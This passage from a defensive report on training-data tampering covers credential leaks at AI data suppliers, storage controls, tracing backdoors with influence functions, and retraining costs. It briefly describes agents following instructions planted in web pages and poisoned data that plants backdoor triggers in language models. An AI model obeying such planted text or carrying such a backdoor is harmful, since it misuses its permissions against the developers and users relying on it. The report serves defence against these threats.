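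Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the malicious code was gone within hours of its discovery. The intruder had access to Mercor for longer, from 24 to 30 March, according to the company's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which confirms that the intruder downloaded data. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports said that some customers' datasets had been exposed.

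In its final account in June, Mercor (2026) said it had quickly discovered the activity itself. It called the impact on customer information "very limited", because many customers work on their own platforms. Neither that account nor the breach notice says whether the stolen credentials allowed writing, or whether anybody checked the datasets for changes. Customers need to know both, since altered data could end up in their models. A customer that had hashed its deliveries before 24 March could check those files for later changes, but it would have no earlier version to compare with anything delivered during the breach.

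Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor wrote in June that all frontier labs had since increased their work with it. However, Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has stopped using the company.

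Scale AI, another data supplier, exposed project files without any credential being stolen. In June 2025, *Business Insider* found 85 Google Docs containing instructions, training data and other project material for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that anyone with the link could open them and edit some of them. It is unclear how long they had been open, and there is no report that an outsider changed one. Write access to labelling instructions would be especially useful to an attacker, because honest contractors following altered instructions would produce the false labels.

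Employees can also expose training data to one another. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta's collection of data from employees' computers for AI training led to an internal leak. Meta then paused the programme, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). The leak breached confidentiality, but no tampering was reported.

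### Tokens in public code

The best-documented case of accidental write access is older, from July 2020, when Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to image-recognition models in a public code repository. The link contained a SAS token, a signed web address that gives anyone who has it access to Azure cloud storage. The researchers meant to share only the models, but the token covered the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files such as backups of two employees' computers. It also gave full control, so anyone who found the link could overwrite or delete the files.

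Wiz, a security company, gives the timeline in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but a day after that date somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz found it in June 2023 while scanning the internet for exposed storage, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, after it had been public for almost three years. Microsoft (2023) admits that its own scanner had already found the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive.

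Microsoft reported no risk to customers, and neither company reported any altered files. Proving that nobody had changed them could have been difficult, because Azure does not record the creation of such tokens and logs their use in detail only if administrators turn this on for each storage account. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have used them to infect other researchers' machines.

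Write access to public datasets has leaked in the same way. In November 2023, Lasso Security searched public code for access tokens to the hosting site Hugging Face and found 1,681 valid ones, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. According to SecurityWeek, 655 users' tokens had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' accounts. The Decoder reports that Lasso could have changed 14 datasets, which had tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. It is unclear how long the tokens had been public or whether anyone else had used them. A poisoned file would have come from the correct address under the real publisher's name, but a signature made with a separate key would have exposed the change.

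### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, accuses a former doctoral intern of sabotaging a research team's model training in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. It dismissed him in August, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company later confirmed firing someone for having "maliciously interfered" with training. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to TechNode (2024), and said its official projects were unaffected. Marketing-Interactive reports that he denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern.

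The intern's alleged sabotage involved writing and modifying code, and there is no claim that he touched the training data. Stricter permissions on a data lake would therefore not have prevented it. He was an authorised user, so requiring a second person to approve changes to training code might have prevented it.

### IBM's figures on missing access controls

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Of all 602 organisations, only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. IBM (2025) had reported AI breaches at 13% of organisations, 97% of which lacked proper controls.

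These percentages describe the sample and can't be generalised to all companies. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) explains that the Ponemon Institute, which did the research, chose organisations by judgement instead of at random and did not test whether those that declined to take part differed from those that agreed. The answers are self-reported, and IBM sells the kind of identity and security products that the findings favour. The sample also changes each year, so the rise from 13% doesn't show that the same companies became less secure.

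The 92% is less striking next to the rest of the sample. If both questions measured the same thing, 60% of all the organisations lacked these controls, including about half of those that had no AI breach. A company may also judge its controls more harshly after a breach. The difference is still large enough to take seriously, but it does not show how many breaches better controls would have prevented. IBM's category also includes stolen data and attacks on finished models, so it is a poor guide to how often anyone tampers with training data.

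### Controls that still work after a theft

Several controls can limit the damage once an attacker has a valid credential, but each is weaker against an administrator with full rights or an attacker who has taken over that administrator's account.

**Write-once storage** prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. Amazon's S3 Object Lock has a governance mode, in which accounts with a special permission can remove the lock, and a compliance mode, in which not even the cloud account's owner can. Even in compliance mode, an administrator could upload a new version under the same name. A training job that loads the file by name would then get the new version, so the job should specify the version and check its hash. The administrator could also delete the encryption key, which would leave the locked file intact but unreadable, or close the cloud account.

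**Object versioning** keeps the old copy whenever someone overwrites or deletes a file. It helps undo mistakes and damage by thieves whose stolen credential allows ordinary writes but not permanent deletion. But an administrator can delete the old versions, or shorten the retention period and wait for the storage system to delete them. The second method is harder to notice because the deletions look like routine cleanup.

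Two-person approval for permanent deletion stops one stolen account from destroying the clean copies. It must also cover changes to the retention period, the encryption keys and the approval rule itself. Otherwise an administrator can switch the rule off, or create a second account and approve their own request.

Each entry in a **tamper-evident log** includes a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator could still stop logging before making a change, or rewrite the entire log if nobody outside the system has a copy of a recent hash. The log also has to record the right events. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, does not record reads and writes of individual files unless the customer turns this on.

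**Alerts on unusual writes** work best when they depend on which account wrote and where, rather than how much. A few megabytes of poison would not trigger a volume alert in a data lake that receives terabytes. But in a zone where only the copying service may add files, a single write from another account is suspicious, and so is any overwrite. An administrator can mute the alert or make the change through the copying service's account, so the alerts should also go to somebody whom that administrator does not manage.

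A developer can reduce most of these weaknesses by keeping a second copy of the approved and frozen zones in a separate cloud account with different administrators. The second account should fetch the files itself, so that no credential in the first account can write to the copy. It should also keep old versions, because it will copy any poisoned files along with the clean ones.

### AI agents with write access

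AI agents that run cleaning scripts or move files also need accounts. IBM warns that such accounts often have elevated privileges and are hard to track. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 46% of the organisations secure "non-human identities" in AI workflows, a term that covers agents, service accounts and access keys. Only 36% of those organisations, or about one in six of the whole sample, monitor how these identities behave.

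IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) recommends giving each agent narrow permissions that the system enforces while the agent runs, keeping an audit trail, and recording who is responsible for each agent. In a data lake, this means giving each agent its own account and a short-lived credential for the folders it needs. An agent that cleans data should not be able to approve batches, permanently delete files or change permissions.

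Agents that read web pages also need these limits because a quarantined page may contain instructions addressed to them. If an agent follows those instructions, the page's author can use the agent's permissions without stealing credentials. A second agent built on the same model might follow them too, so it should not count as the second person in a two-person rule.

### Finding the first bad write

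After discovering that a credential was stolen, the developer should cancel it and suspend every rule that deletes old files or logs. To find the first bad write, the developer then lists in chronological order everything the stolen account wrote and works back to the earliest write that the account's owner cannot explain.

The search for tampering has to start from the date the credential was exposed, rather than the date someone noticed. In the Microsoft case, every change to that storage account since July 2020 would have been suspect. A thief may also have used the first account to get into others, so the search has to include any credentials that account could read or create. Signed hashes can narrow the search, because a file that still matches a root signed before the exposure has not changed.

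The developer then uses provenance records to list every dataset and model made from the altered files, and restores each file to its last version before the first bad write. Restoring only the affected files is usually better than returning the whole data lake to an earlier date, which would discard weeks of legitimate work. Each restored file should match its signed hash. The developer then checks that nobody has changed the cleaning scripts and reruns the cleaning jobs that used the altered files.

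The poisoned versions are worth keeping in a locked folder that no training job can read. Investigators may find the trigger in them, and the developer can then use it to test the affected models.

### When the clean copy has expired

A developer can follow all these steps and still have no clean version to restore. If the storage system deletes replaced versions after 30 days, and an attacker with a curator's credential poisons a file 60 days before anyone notices, the clean version will have been deleted 30 days before the poisoning is discovered.

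| Date | Event | Versions in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The attacker replaces clean version A with poisoned version B | A, B |
| 31 March | The 30-day rule deletes A | B |
| 10 April | A routine job removes duplicates from B and saves the result as C | B, C |
| 30 April | The developer discovers the poison | B, C |
| 10 May | The rule will delete B unless somebody suspends it | C |

Versioning worked as designed, but both remaining versions contain poison. Nightly backups with the same 30-day limit would not help either, since the oldest would date from 31 March. If the logs also expire after 30 days, the record of the first bad write is gone, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the attack began with the routine job on 10 April.

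A clean version survives only if the retention period is longer than the time between the first bad write and when somebody suspends deletion. Thirty days is very short by this standard. Baker Donelson gives IBM's average time to identify and contain a breach as 247 days. That figure covers all data breaches and includes containment, so it is only a rough guide, but poison that causes no visible fault could easily go unnoticed for as long. Even a year's retention would not have covered the Microsoft token.

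Longer retention may cost less than it seems, because the system stores extra copies only of files that change. If a lake holds *S* terabytes and jobs replace a fraction *c* of it each day, keeping old versions for *R* days takes about *S* × *c* × *R* terabytes. For a one-terabyte text corpus of which 1% changes daily, old versions take up 0.3 terabytes after 30 days and 3.65 after a year. Storing that much costs little compared with training a large model. The approved and frozen zones should change much less than 1% a day, so a developer could keep their old versions for as long as any model trained on them remains in use.

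If version A is gone, a copy may survive elsewhere, perhaps with the supplier, in a public archive or in an older training set. The developer can use the signed hash to confirm that a copy from an untrusted place is the original. If no copy matches, the safest choice is to discard the whole file, because removing only the records that look malicious would depend on the kind of screening that the poison may have been designed to pass.

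### Tracing a behaviour back to records

Sometimes a developer has a misbehaving model but no suspicious file. The most direct way to find the cause is to remove a record, retrain and see whether the behaviour disappears, but this takes a training run for every record. Influence functions, an older statistical technique that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining.

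Let *f*(θ) measure the behaviour of a model with weights θ, for example the log-probability that it issues a malicious command after the trigger. If the model trained on *n* records, the estimated effect of removing record *z* is

Δ*f* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's error on the record, and its gradient ∇*L* shows how that error changes with each weight. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the average error over all the records rises as the weights move. The gradient ∇*f* converts the estimated change in the weights into a change in behaviour.

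For example, suppose a model with one weight learns the average of the numbers 2, 2, 2, 3 and 11, so training sets the weight to 4. If the error is half the squared difference, *H* is 1 and the gradient for the record 11 is 4 − 11 = −7. The formula predicts that removing this record will change the weight by −7/5, or −1.4. Retraining on the other four numbers gives 2.25, a change of −1.75. The estimate correctly identifies 11 as the most influential record but understates its effect by a fifth.

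The errors can be much larger in deep networks. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Many of the highest-scoring passages were plausibly related to the model's answers, but reversing the order of two key phrases in a passage could reduce its score to almost zero.

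Poisoning is harder to trace because many records often contribute to the same behaviour. Removing any one of the 250 documents behind the gibberish backdoor would probably change almost nothing, so each could have a low score even though together they caused the behaviour. To start tracing, the developer also has to know the trigger or at least have an example of the bad behaviour.

Influence functions are therefore more useful for making a shortlist of suspect records than for proving the cause. Adding up the scores by supplier or delivery may help, since the poisoned records probably arrived together. The developer can then remove the highest-scoring delivery, retrain and test whether the behaviour has gone. Running this test on a smaller model would take less compute, but that model might not learn the same backdoor.

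### Whether to retrain

Restoring the data does not repair models already trained on the poisoned version. If the poison was only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the model from before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again on clean data. This is usually cheap enough that there is little reason to keep the poisoned model.

Pretraining is much more expensive to repeat. The developer could resume from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any poison, but this saves little if the poisoned documents are scattered at random. The first of *k* poisoned documents appears, on average, 1/(*k* + 1) of the way through training. For 250 documents that is 0.4%, or about step 400 of 100,000, so the developer would have to repeat nearly the whole run. If all the poison came in one delivery that the developer added for the last tenth of training, resuming from a checkpoint would save 90%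 of the work.

Continuing to train on clean text is cheaper but may leave the backdoor in place, so it makes sense only if the developer knows the trigger and can test whether the behaviour has disappeared.

As a rough rule, retraining is worthwhile if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model has a backdoor that somebody will use, *D* is the damage it would do and *C* is the cost of retraining. If retraining costs $5 million and the damage could reach $200 million, retraining is justified when *p* is above 2.5%. Nobody can estimate *p* precisely, but the developer can reduce *D* during the investigation by limiting what the model can do, for example by removing a coding agent's access to the terminal and to stored passwords.
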